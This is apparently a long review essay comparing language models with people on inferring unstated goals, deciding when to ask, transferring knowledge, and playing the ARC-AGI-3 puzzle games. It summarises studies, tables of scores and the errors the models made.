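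Since o1 won the easier version, its difficulty with the other probably lies in working out what the other party thinks and using that to choose what to say. If it had lost both, it might have been bad at the game or confused by the rules. Moore and colleagues suggest that language models may do well on other tests of theory of mind through simpler predictive abilities.

The experiment tested one model from 2024, and planning scores rose a great deal between o1 and the models of 2026. Its result is a reason to test prediction and persuasion separately in newer models, but it isn't evidence that those models would still lose.

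### Going to look for the evidence

In the planning tests above, the prompt contained all the available evidence. The phone assistants that Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested had to find it, for example by opening the user's calendar. Their 205 scenarios cover four kinds of unstated requirement:

- unstated aims that the circumstances reveal (70 scenarios)
- irreversible damage, such as deleting the only copy of a file (56)
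- privacy, such as removing internal comments from an email thread before forwarding it (46)
- accessibility, such as larger text for a user with poor sight (33)

The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3 per cent of the scenarios. It met 73 per cent of the individual criteria on average, so its failures were often partial. GPT-5 passed 44.9 per cent, but its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 passed only 20.5 and 33.7 per cent. Longer thinking raised GPT-5.2's score by 1.4 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by 1.5, both well within the margin of error. The other models gained nothing or got slightly worse.

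Sirdeshmukh and Wetter also examined 156 runs in which a model met only some of the criteria, concentrating on cases where it could have found the missing information. Some models acted before checking the calendar or the accessibility settings. Others turned on a feature without the settings it depended on, or changed something permanently without checking whether the change should be temporary. Acting before checking may help explain why longer thinking helped so little. A model can't deduce a calendar entry it hasn't read, so extra reasoning helps only if it leads the model to open the calendar.

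The 48.3 per cent depends heavily on the rule that a scenario stayed in the set only if it divided the leading models. Suppose a filter used two equally good models and kept a request only if one passed and the other failed. Each model would then pass about half of the remaining requests, whether it failed one everyday request in five or one in a thousand, because the filter would remove every request that both got right. The real filter used more models, so its effect is less exact, but it pushes scores in the same direction.

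Both researchers work for Labelbox, which sells data and labelling services to AI developers and stands to gain if developers conclude that their models need a new kind of training. That doesn't make the scores wrong, and the scenario printed in the paper is reasonable, but it is another reason to want an independent test with requests from real users.

### Whether it helps to think about intent first

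An obvious remedy is to make the model first work out what the user wants. Two studies tried this and got different results.

*RoboBench* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested models as the planning component of a robot, and its results now include models from 2026. In one part, the model sees a picture of a scene and writes a plan for the same goal under two instructions, one that states the goal ("Retrieve a drink") and one that implies it ("I'm thirsty"). Another model scores each plan out of 100 by comparing its steps with a reference plan and simulating what would happen.

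| | Goal stated | Goal implied |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.9 | 61.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.6 | 50.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.9 | 61.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.3 | 59.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.5 | 30.8 |
| GPT-5.4 without the pictures | 74.9 | 38.5 |
| People | 59.9 | 61.1 |

Every model did worse when the instruction only implied the goal, but people did not. Even so, the two Claude models matched the human score on implied goals and beat it by a wide margin on stated ones. The human scores may be low because a plan gets full marks only if it uses the benchmark's list of robot actions in the expected way.

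The last comparison for GPT-5.4 suggests that difficulty understanding intentions explains only part of the drop. With a stated goal, GPT-5.4 did just as well without the pictures, presumably because the instruction names the object and the rest of the plan is routine. With an implied goal, removing the pictures lowered its score by 12 points. A model that correctly infers that a thirsty person wants a drink still has to find one on the table, so some of the drop may reflect trouble recognizing objects in the pictures.

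Luo and colleagues then asked three models to infer the user's intent, pick out the relevant objects and state the desired result before answering. They compared the models' answers to 61 planning questions and 39 yes-or-no questions with and without this prompt.

| | Planning score, usual prompt | Planning score, intent first | Yes-or-no accuracy, usual prompt | Yes-or-no accuracy, intent first |
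|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.6 | 45.2 | 53.8% | 59.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.2 | 34.2 | 64.1% | 59.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.5 | 36.4 | 56.4% | 61.5% |

Prompting produced no consistent gain. Each change in the yes-or-no column amounts to two questions out of 39. The researchers conclude that the models have a weakness that prompting can't fix, but the sample is too small for such a firm conclusion. It could easily have missed a gain of a few points.

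*AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026; not the group that wrote the paired car-wash questions) reports a gain from a similar step. Its test is set in a simulated town, where a user might ask, "Where is Lin Wei?" The model can see that she is in the café. But the user may want to know whether she is free to talk, and the model can learn that only by calling a tool that looks up her private state.

Before using any tools, the AURA system asks a language model what else the user might want to know. The model also estimates, from 0 to 1, the gap between the literal question and the underlying need. A gap of 0.6, for example, allows up to three look-ups, and a gap below 0.2 allows none. GPT-4o-mini ran the agents and also scored, from 0 to 1, how well each answer met the underlying need. The test covered 100 questions, each asked three times.

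| Method | Score for meeting the hidden need |
|---|---|
| No tools, literal question only | 0.223 |
| Tools, no step to infer intent | 0.733 |
| AURA | 0.804 |
| AURA with only the limit on look-ups | 0.827 |

Most of the improvement came from access to the tools, which raised the score by 0.51. Inferring intent added another 0.07, a small but statistically reliable gain that also appeared with two other models. AURA did even better when it used the gap only to set the maximum number of look-ups and ignored its own suggestions about which tools to call. Those suggestions sometimes led it to a plausible but less useful tool.

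The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. In the simulated town, thinking about intent could lead the model to fetch a fact it didn't have. In the robot test, all the information was already in the picture, so the same step could only help the model interpret what it saw. AURA's prompt also included worked examples of large and small gaps. Without them, its gain in a 25-question pilot fell from 0.16 to 0.035, which is indistinguishable from zero. The robot prompt listed steps to follow, but its description mentions no such examples. The models also differ, since GPT-4o-mini is small and older, whereas the robot study tested three leading models, which may already consider intent without being told to. Luo and colleagues accept that weaker models might benefit more.

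The scoring favoured AURA too. A robot plan has to be built around one goal, so it fails if the guess about the user's intent is wrong. An answer about Lin Wei can give her location, her mood and her plans for the afternoon, and isn't marked down if the user wanted only one of these. Human raters found no significant overall advantage for AURA's answers over the simpler tool-using agent's, and rated AURA lower on factual accuracy. Its answers were almost twice as long, and in the pilot it took about 14 seconds per question, compared with two for the simpler agent.

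Li and colleagues acknowledge that the system writes more, and that a larger share of what it writes is unsupported by what it looked up. They also found no benefit on three outside tests, in which the relevant facts were either already in the prompt or impossible to look up. Their result is therefore best read as evidence that a model should look things up more often when a question is likely to hide another one.

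### Asking instead of guessing

A model can't look up a preference that nobody has written down. Sikes and Sreedharan give the example of a user who tells a bank's chatbot to pay her rent. She expects it to schedule the payment for the end of the month, on her credit card. The chatbot instead pays at once from her current account, leaving her with overdraft fees that it could have prevented by asking a single question.

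Whether to ask depends on how sure the model is, what a mistake would cost and how much trouble the question causes. Let *p* be the probability that the model's best guess is right, *L* the cost of acting on a wrong guess and *c* the cost of asking. If the user's answer would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*.

In the example of the woman in the street, the guess has a probability of *p* = 0.88 of being right. If a wrong guess would waste ten minutes of her time, the expected loss is 1.2 minutes, so a question that takes half a minute is worth asking. If it would waste only one minute, guessing is better. An assistant about to delete files that have no backup should ask even if it is 99.9 per cent sure.

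To apply this rule, a model needs reasonable estimates of *p* and *L*. AURA's gap score is a rough substitute for this calculation, but for look-ups instead of questions. The score was useful for deciding whether to look anything up, but it was poor at estimating how much a look-up would help. The questions with the largest estimated gaps gained least from the method, with a correlation of −0.33.

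Sikes and Sreedharan first tested whether models ask questions without being told to. None of the four models did. However, the prompt told them to name the person's goals, so asking a question would have meant disobeying it. The result is therefore weak evidence about how models behave in an ordinary conversation.

In a second experiment, the prompt included an instruction to ask questions. A version of DeepSeek-R1 played the user and answered the questions, because hiring people would have cost too much. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which each model then found exactly the right set of hidden goals.

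| Domain | Gemma, guessing | Gemma, after asking | Qwen, guessing | Qwen, after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 18 | 55 | 27 | 35 |
| Childsnack | 24 | 32 | 25 | 22 |
| Driverlog | 32 | 42 | 45 | 45 |
| Rovers | 29 | 39 | 56 | 52 |
| Satellite | 8 | 9 | 15 | 16 |

Gemma's average rose from 22 to 35 per cent, mostly because of Blocksworld, while Qwen's stayed at 34 per cent. Qwen averaged about four questions per task and Gemma about two, so more questions didn't guarantee a better result. Qwen's questions were mostly about why the person's plan contained steps that the stated goals didn't require. One question in the Rovers domain was whether the person wanted a picture of a certain site, given that the plan included calibrating the camera for it. This approach, inverse planning followed by a request for confirmation, seems sensible.

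Asking also made both models more likely to add goals that the person didn't have. Qwen did so in 11 per cent of its answers when it guessed and in 36 per cent after it had asked. For Gemma, the share rose from 17 to 33 per cent. A robot that acts on invented goals could do things that nobody wanted, which may be worse than leaving a job half done.

The simulated user makes these results hard to interpret. It often replied with a full list of the goals, which left the questioner with little to infer. At other times it was wrong, for example when it claimed the robot's incomplete list was exhaustive. Real people also give poor answers, but probably not in the same ways. The study didn't measure how much time or patience the questions would require from a real user, so it can't show when asking is worth the trouble.

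Sirdeshmukh and Wetter did not let the assistants ask users questions, arguing that assistants often run in the background, where interruptions are unwelcome. They describe knowing when to ask as a separate skill that deserves its own test. The rule makes sense for adjusting the volume, but less so for their scenarios about irreversible damage, where a question is a minor interruption compared with the harm. An assistant that would normally have checked with the user before deleting anything had to act on its best guess, and may have failed for that reason.

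### Wants that nobody could infer

A low score on a test of goal inference shows a weakness in the model only if someone else could have done better with the same evidence. If there is a bakery next door to the café, the woman is equally likely to walk north whether she wants coffee or bread. The two values of *P*(*a* | *G*) are the same, so they cancel, and any observer, however intelligent, is left with the prior.

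This objection applies most clearly to goal recognition with few observations. When Gusmão and colleagues showed a tenth of the plan in Blocksworld, the models saw fewer than two actions on average and had to choose among about 20 goals. The landmark program found the true goal only 44 per cent of the time, so GPT-4o's 43 per cent may be close to the best possible with so few actions, although GPT-4o named more goals per answer. Nobody calculated the best possible score, but in principle someone could, because the prompt contains the rules and all the possible goals.

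Comparing answers with the probabilities would also be fairer than counting correct guesses. An observer who gives the café an 88 per cent chance has judged the evidence correctly even if the woman turns out to want the library. Some of the models did badly by this standard because they were overconfident. In one case, GPT-4o chose a single goal when several fitted the observed actions equally well.

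AURA's questions are also open to some doubt, because the researchers wrote the hidden needs themselves and a question like "Where is Lin Wei?" could have several. Two people who sorted the 25 pilot questions by type of hidden need agreed well but far from perfectly, scoring 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Even a version that was given the right tools in advance scored only 0.861 on the pilot, not much more than AURA's 0.803.

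The objection is much weaker against the phone and robot tests. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if every reviewer agreed, and the reviewers checked that an assistant could discover the requirement and that ordinary users would share it. In the robot test, people did as well with implied goals as with stated ones, so the implied goals could be inferred. Impossible questions therefore can't explain all of the models' losses in these tests.

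Inferring a goal correctly isn't always enough, either. The tenant may want to pay her rent by credit card when the chatbot has access only to her current account. Even if it understood her perfectly, the chatbot would have to choose between paying now from that account and paying late, and she may never have thought about which she would prefer. Sikes and Sreedharan set such cases aside because their study is about identifying goals, not achieving them.

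## Using knowledge in a new setting without being told to

A model may understand a goal and still fail to use knowledge that would help it. People do this too. In a well-known experiment, most students ignored a story they had just memorised until someone hinted that it might be useful. Language models fail in several such ways. A short reminder reduces some of these failures, while others remain until further training gives the model an ability it lacked.

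### A fortress and a tumour

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) asked students how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays. A strong ray would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path, and a weak one would leave the tumour unharmed. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

Some students had first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on every road would blow up under a large force, so he splits his army into small groups and sends them down different roads to arrive together. The table shows how many students found the solution with rays, including partial versions.

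| What the students had | Students | Found the solution |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 50 | 8% |
| The story in front of them, and a hint to use it | 47 | 76% |
| Three memorised stories, no hint | 15 | 20% |
| Three memorised stories, and a hint | 12 | 92% |
| One memorised story, before any hint | 37 | 43% |
| The same students after a hint | 37 | 76% |

The third and fourth rows are the most informative. The students in both groups memorised the fortress story and two unrelated ones for what they thought was a memory test. The hint was only that one of the stories might help. Both groups remembered the fortress story equally well, so most of those without the hint knew the story but didn't use it. Two of the three who succeeded without the hint said they hadn't thought of using the stories.

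Novick and Holyoak (1991) attribute a gap of this kind to trouble retrieving the earlier problem. Pedone (2001) reports that typically about 10 per cent of people solve the problem with no story, 30 per cent solve it with a story but no hint, and roughly another 50 per cent solve it after a hint. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, also found that a hint helped.

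People sometimes fail to transfer a solution even when they get a hint. In another of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, 22 students came up with the general's plan themselves and read in the instructions that the first problem might help with the second. Only nine of them found the solution with rays. A model's failure to transfer a lesson therefore doesn't show that it is worse at this than people, unless people succeed under the same conditions.

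### Seven levers and a locked door

*Grounding Before Generalizing* (Xiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with people on a puzzle called OpenLock. The player faces a locked door and seven levers, four of which matter. Each attempt allows two lever moves and one try at the door, and the player has 30 attempts to find three solutions. In a "common cause" room, one lever frees three others, and any of those three unlocks the door. In a "common effect" room, any of three levers frees a fourth, which unlocks the door.

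The models played through text. In the transfer condition, the prompt also listed the three solutions to an earlier room of the same type, whose levers were in different places. The table gives the average number of attempts.

| | Without earlier experience | With earlier experience |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20.7 | 13.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 19.4 | 17.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.8 | 17.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.7 | 12.9 |
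| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.1 | 7.3 |

Only the changes for people and Gemini were statistically reliable. People also benefited immediately, finding their first solution after an average of 5.0 attempts instead of 9.0. No model found its first solution reliably faster. Gemini and DeepSeek improved only on the second solution, where Gemini's average fell from 3.3 attempts to 1.1.

Xiang and colleagues conclude that people immediately apply an abstract structure they have already learned to a new room, whereas a model has to find one solution in that room before it can match the structure to particular levers. They call this a qualitative difference between people and current AI.

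A simpler explanation is that knowing the structure gives a player very little help in finding the first solution. In a common cause room, a careful player can push levers until one moves. A locked lever stays where it is, so if the first push fails, the player can use the second to test another lever. Once the player knows which lever moves, three of the other six will unlock the door. On average, this player first opens the door after about 3.5 attempts, and knowing the structure in advance doesn't reduce that number because it doesn't reveal which lever is which.

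Without an earlier example, Gemini needed 4.75 attempts to find its first solution, averaged over both types of room, so it had little left to gain. The structure becomes useful after the first success, when the player can keep the first lever and change the second. Gemini then needed hardly more than one attempt, which is close to perfect. This explanation is weaker for common effect rooms, where the structure can save some attempts from the start by ruling out certain pairs.

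The human data, from *Human Causal Transfer* (Edmonds, Kubricht and colleagues, 2018), raise another difficulty. Participants worked through six simpler rooms before the one that counted. The levers that mattered were grey and the others white, so practice could teach people to ignore the white ones. With that knowledge alone, the careful player in a common cause room would need 2 attempts instead of 3.5. Practice also taught people how to work the controls. The models read the earlier solutions as a list of lever positions, without the colours.

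People did transfer the structure itself. Edmonds and colleagues had other participants practise on the opposite type of room, who then needed more attempts in the final room than people who had practised on the same type as the final room. But Edmonds and colleagues report total attempts, not attempts to the first solution, so their results don't show how much of people's early advantage came from the structure.

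Xiang and colleagues also point out that the models did better in one type of room than the other, and say that people did not. But Edmonds and colleagues found that people needed more attempts in common effect rooms, both after practice on similar rooms and in the transfer test. An uneven score is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks an abstract idea of cause and effect.

None of this explains why GPT-5.2 gained nothing on the second solution either, although its prompt included the earlier solutions. A fairer experiment would give models six practice rooms, with half of the models practising on the opposite type, and compare their second solutions as well as their first.

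### Knowing what Mary believes

In *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) collected 1,147 two-sentence stories and asked three questions about each. In one story, a can of Pringles in a supermarket has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks it up and walks to the cashier. The questions are whether Mary is aware of the mould (she isn't), whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould (she will pay), and whether paying would be reasonable (it would).

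The leading models tested, including GPT-5, got the first question right more than 95 per cent of the time. GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored at least 30 percentage points lower on the second question, where OpenAI's o1-preview did best, with 84 per cent. Models generally did even worse on the third.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, October 2026) examined this gap in three open models. Llama-3.1-8B recognised what the character knew 99.4 per cent of the time but predicted the character's behaviour correctly only 28.9 per cent of the time. Each question has two possible answers, so random guessing would score 50 per cent. Llama usually predicted what Mary would do if she knew about the mould.

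When the prompt reminded Llama of the character's mental state, its score on predicting behaviour rose to 63.2 per cent. Llama could already infer that mental state almost every time, so the gain is good evidence that it had knowledge it wasn't using. But even with the reminder, it got more than a third of the predictions wrong, so failing to recall the character's beliefs can't be the whole problem. Stating a hidden constraint had a similar effect on some models in the paired car-wash questions.

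Answered examples that improved a model's answers to one question could also worsen its answers to another. Giving Llama an example from the same kind of story raised its behaviour score to 66 per cent but lowered its judgement score from 26 to 14 per cent. GPT-oss-20B got only 3.1 per cent of the judgement questions right, which means it almost always called Mary's action unreasonable. It may have answered whether buying mouldy chips is a good idea, rather than the question asked. Examples from other kinds of story raised its score to 42 per cent, still worse than guessing.

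Saxena and colleagues caution that such recoveries don't show that the model already had the knowledge, because an example may teach it something it lacked. A failure that persists after one kind of help also doesn't show that the model lacks the ability, because another kind might work.

Results for newer models are mixed:

- A study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that GPT-5 was nearly perfect at saying where someone with a false belief thinks an object is, even at low reasoning effort. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini made many errors.
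- In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), models had to plan actions that would lead others to hold certain beliefs, without talking to them. GPT-5 completed about 80 per cent of the tasks, more than the human participants.
- *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 generally do no better than ordinary models on theory-of-mind tests, and that more reasoning effort lowered the scores of o3 and o4-mini. On one test, DeepSeek-R1 improved dramatically when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options.

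The second result is the most relevant here, because the model had to act on what it knew about other people's beliefs. GPT-5's failures on direct questions about those beliefs also didn't predict which tasks it would fail, though they did for some other models. So GPT-5's low score on predicting what Mary will do can't be treated as a measure of its general ability to use such knowledge. Its weakness may depend on how the question is asked. Repeating the test with reminders and without answer options would help show whether it does.

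### Facts from separate documents

Mary's story is in the prompt, where the model can reread it, but models have more trouble combining facts they learned in training. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues found that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but given the parent's name, it could identify the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time.

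The way models learn helps explain this. Suppose a training document says, "The architect of the Orrin lighthouse is Maud Feld." Training on that sentence makes "Maud Feld" more likely to follow a mention of the lighthouse, but it doesn't directly make the lighthouse more likely to follow a mention of Maud Feld. If the sentence is in the prompt, the order hardly matters, because the model can find the name and read the text next to it.

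A two-hop question takes two facts to answer. Suppose one document says, "Maud Feld designed the Orrin lighthouse," another says, "Maud Feld comes from Tarsk," and someone asks where the lighthouse's architect comes from. If both sentences are in the prompt, the model can find the architect's name in the first and look for the same name in the second. If it learned them in training, it has to recall the name, which isn't in the question, and then use it to recall the town. A model that answers immediately must do both in a single pass through the network. A chain of thought makes this much easier, because once the model has written "Maud Feld", it only has to recall where she comes from.

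In *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts and tested whether the models could combine two of them to answer a question. Without a chain of thought, the models did no better than chance when the two facts came from separate documents. They could combine the facts if they wrote out their reasoning, or if both facts had appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. A later version of the paper reports that models sometimes succeeded without written reasoning when one of the facts was real and already familiar, so the failure is not a strict limit on what a model can do in a single forward pass.

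Newer models have improved at two-hop questions about real facts. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, reported in January 2026 that Gemini 3 Pro answered about 60 per cent of his questions without written reasoning. In ordinary use, a reasoning model can avoid most of the difficulty by writing down the intermediate fact.

Writing out its reasoning helps a model less with reversed facts. A model that can't recall the lighthouse from Maud Feld's name has to think of possible buildings and check the architect of each. Developers can get round the problem by adding reversed versions of sentences to the training data or by letting the model search the web. The original celebrity questions are now a poor test of progress because people have quoted them so often that newer models have probably seen the answers in both directions.

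### What practice teaches

Practice in combining facts might give a model a general habit of doing so. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea with invented grammar in *From Copying to Composition*. A prompt might define "-or" as big, "-um" as one and "-nak" as many, and give "zud-or-um" as the name for one big zud. The model then has to name many big wugs. The right answer is "wug-or-nak", but a model that copies the endings from the nearest example will write "wug-or-um".

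Of 17 models, six clearly preferred the copied answer, eight clearly preferred the right one and three fell in between. Size didn't determine which answer a model preferred, since the 12-billion-parameter Pythia copied while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B combined the endings correctly.

Yang and colleagues then trained some of the smaller models further. When they replaced 3 per cent of the training text with documents that defined such endings and asked questions about them, a model went from almost never writing the right form to writing it almost every time. The model had to practise answering from the definitions; passages that merely contained definitions had no such effect, even after a billion tokens of further training.

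Five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters either learned the word-endings task almost perfectly or improved on it, but they showed no general gain on other tests of combining known parts. Another set of exercises, rewritten from real documents, taught a model to follow whatever meaning a prompt gives to a label. This raised its accuracy on three unfamiliar classification tests by 4 to 18 points when the labels were made-up symbols. It didn't help with the word endings, and scores on a set of questions about relations between people and objects fell by a few points.

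Yang and colleagues also tried to stop a model from copying by penalising the parts of its attention that favoured the copied answer until those parts gave almost no weight to the misleading ending. The model still never wrote the right form. If copying had been the only obstacle, suppressing it should have helped. The model therefore seems to lack the ability, whereas Llama's predictions about Mary improved as soon as someone reminded it of information it already had.

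The results fit the sceptics' suspicion that models learn many separate skills where a person might learn one. But the models were small, and the exercises closely resembled the test. A frontier model is trained on thousands of kinds of task, which might produce the general habit that training on one kind of exercise did not.

### Separating missing knowledge from unused knowledge

Gick and Holyoak's design has two problems as a test of whether models use knowledge without being told to. A hint may give away part of the solution, and the model may have seen the test problems in training. To address both, researchers could invent a method, then train one copy of a model on documents that explain it and another copy on documents of the same length that don't. They would then give both copies new problems that the method solves, with increasing amounts of help.

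| Help in the prompt | What it means if the trained model first succeeds here |
|---|---|
| None | It uses the method unprompted |
| "Something you have learned may help" | It can find the method but doesn't think to look |
| The name of the subject in which it learned the method | It has the method but can't find it alone |
| The method in full | It can apply the method but hadn't learned it in a usable form |

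A model that fails even with the full method can't adapt it to the new problem.

Let *n* be the share of problems a model solves without help and *h* the share it solves with the general hint. The difference *h* − *n* for the trained model would overstate its unused knowledge, because the hint might also make a model try harder. Subtracting the same difference for the untrained copy corrects for this:

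*U* = (*h*<sub>trained</sub> − *n*<sub>trained</sub>) − (*h*<sub>copy</sub> − *n*<sub>copy</sub>).

If the trained model goes from 30 to 80 per cent and its copy from 10 to 25, *U* is 50 − 15 = 35 percentage points. The test should also include similar problems on which the method fails, because a hint could lead a model to use the method everywhere. Some prompts similarly led models to infer car-wash constraints that weren't there.

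By this standard, Xiang and colleagues didn't test unprompted transfer, because their prompts contained the earlier solutions. Their setup is closer to the last row of the table than to the first. Games with several levels come closer to testing unprompted transfer if nobody tells the player which earlier lesson applies.

### Patel's question and the mathematics of 2026

In 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why models that had memorised so much of human knowledge had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel suggested that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure.

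The experiments with the fortress story give some reason to doubt this. Most of those students failed to connect just two things they had learned within the same hour. Connections of the kind Patel describes can also go unnoticed in print for years. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson saw that one set of medical papers linked Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, to thick blood, while another reported that fish oil makes blood less thick. He found this connection by deliberately comparing separate bodies of research, and he proposed fish oil as a treatment, which no one appeared to have done in print.

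Swanson's discovery was a two-hop problem with facts in separate documents, but nobody had asked him the question. A reasoning model can answer "What might help with thick blood in Raynaud's syndrome?" by writing down the intermediate step. To make the discovery unprompted, it would have to choose those two facts from millions of possible pairs and recognise that the combination mattered. Patel's question is partly about this choice, which ordinary two-hop tests don't measure.

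The mathematical results of 2026 make Patel's premise harder to defend. In October, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to The Next Web, they include a result about the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers, and a proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, for one class of objects. OpenAI had already used the same model for a claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

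Mathematicians have not yet checked most of this work, as far as public accounts show. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Such a proof is very strong evidence that the conclusion follows, though a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript. OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. It is also hard to judge reliability from the number 722 without knowing how many attempts failed.

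If even a small share of the results are correct and new, the model has probably combined known ideas in ways nobody had published. A difficult proof usually depends on finding the right earlier theorem, and a model that does this without being told which theorem to use has transferred its knowledge unprompted. This is good evidence that models can apply a lesson outside the setting where they learned it.

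A model's new mathematical proof is weaker evidence that models connect distant fields, because a proof can be new and still use only methods from its own specialty. Mathematics also suits training with automatic checks, and a model can try thousands of ideas and keep the few that work. A proposed treatment has to go through a clinical trial, which takes far longer than checking a proof and gives the model much less to learn from.

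We could learn more from the manuscripts if OpenAI published the prompts and failed attempts behind them. Mathematicians could then count how often the model chose its own problem, how often it used a method from another field, and how often a person had suggested that method first.

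## Playing unfamiliar games whose goal is not stated

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games for testing AI models. The player starts without knowing what the controls do, what the rules are or what counts as winning. It has to find out by acting, use what it learns on later levels and finish in few moves, so the games test goal discovery, transfer and planning together. When the games came out in March 2026, the best language model scored 0.5 per cent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard harness and 99.9 per cent in one that let it remember more, and people disagree about which score reflects the model's ability.

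### A paint bucket without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit co-founded by AI researcher François Chollet, describes the design. Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has up to five keys, plus an undo key and a click on any cell, and nothing happens until the player acts. The designers avoided letters, numbers and recognisable pictures, so cultural knowledge should help little. A language model receives each screen as text, with a short prompt telling it to win.

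In a game known only by its code, cd82, the screen shows a container and, in the top left corner, a small picture. One key turns the container and another applies paint with it. Which side gets the paint depends on the direction the container faces. The player has to work out that the picture is a target to copy, then find a sequence of key presses that reproduces it.

Every game has at least six levels. Random play sometimes completes the first, and later levels add new rules and combine them with the old ones. The next level begins when the player reaches the goal, which is clearer confirmation than people usually get when they infer someone's goal from their behaviour.

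### Counting moves against people

ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game and kept it only if at least two of them completed every level on their first attempt. This is what ARC Prize means when it says that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, though a typical person doesn't solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published logs that the average tester scored about 48 per cent on the 25 public games.

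The score depends on how many actions a player takes. Let *h* be the median number of actions among the people who completed a level, and *a* the number the model took. The model's score for that level is

*S* = (*h* / *a*)<sup>2</sup>,

with a cap on the extra credit for beating people. If people need 10 actions and the model needs 20, it scores 25 per cent. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number, so a completed level earns at least 4 per cent and an unfinished one earns nothing.

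Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1 to 5, which add up to 15. A model that matches people on level 1, takes twice as many actions on level 2 and then gets stuck scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25) / 15, or 10 per cent. A model that finishes only the first level, at the human pace, scores 6.7 per cent. A model that did this in one game out of 13 and scored zero in the others would therefore average 0.5 per cent.

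### How GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed

In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent. ARC Prize staff examined 160 of the two models' runs on the public games for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. They wrote a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. They found three systematic errors.

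The most common failure was to identify what an action did without working out its role in the game as a whole. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth that another applied paint. It never inferred that it should turn the container and then dip it to copy the picture, and it scored zero.

The models also mistook the games for others from their training data, such as Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. The game ls20 is about combining keys, but GPT-5.5 took it for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes the model's reasoning: "it could be more like 'Breakout,' with bricks at the top and a paddle." Such an analogy is a reasonable first guess, but the models used their moves on controls and goals that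 belonged to the other game.

A model could finish a level without learning how the game worked. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character, though the game is about matching shapes and pushing them. On the second level, it relied on this false belief and planned to click each target to fill it, and the run never recovered.

Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory too early, whereas GPT-5.5 often came up with the right idea but didn't act on it. In ar25, a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

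GPT-5.5's reasoning comes from separate runs in which ARC Prize prompted it to explain itself, because it returned none in the scored runs. The maze experiments of Kambhampati and colleagues also suggest that such text may not be a reliable record of how a model chose its moves. The moves are harder to dispute, and they show that both models failed almost everywhere.

### From 0.5 to 62.7 per cent

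The scores below all come from the standard harness and 55 "semi-private" games, which ARC Prize doesn't publish but must send to the companies' systems to test their models.

| Model | Tested in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring | 0.18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% |
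| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |

The early and late rows aren't perfectly comparable. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation rewrote the prompt to explicitly invite models to leave notes for their next turn, but didn't retest the six models already tested because that would have cost about $40,000. The later rise from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent came after this change, so the new prompt can't explain it.

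ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had beaten before. According to The Decoder, it was at least as efficient as people on four of them. It also played differently from earlier models, translating games into algebra and working out equations for reflections during testing.

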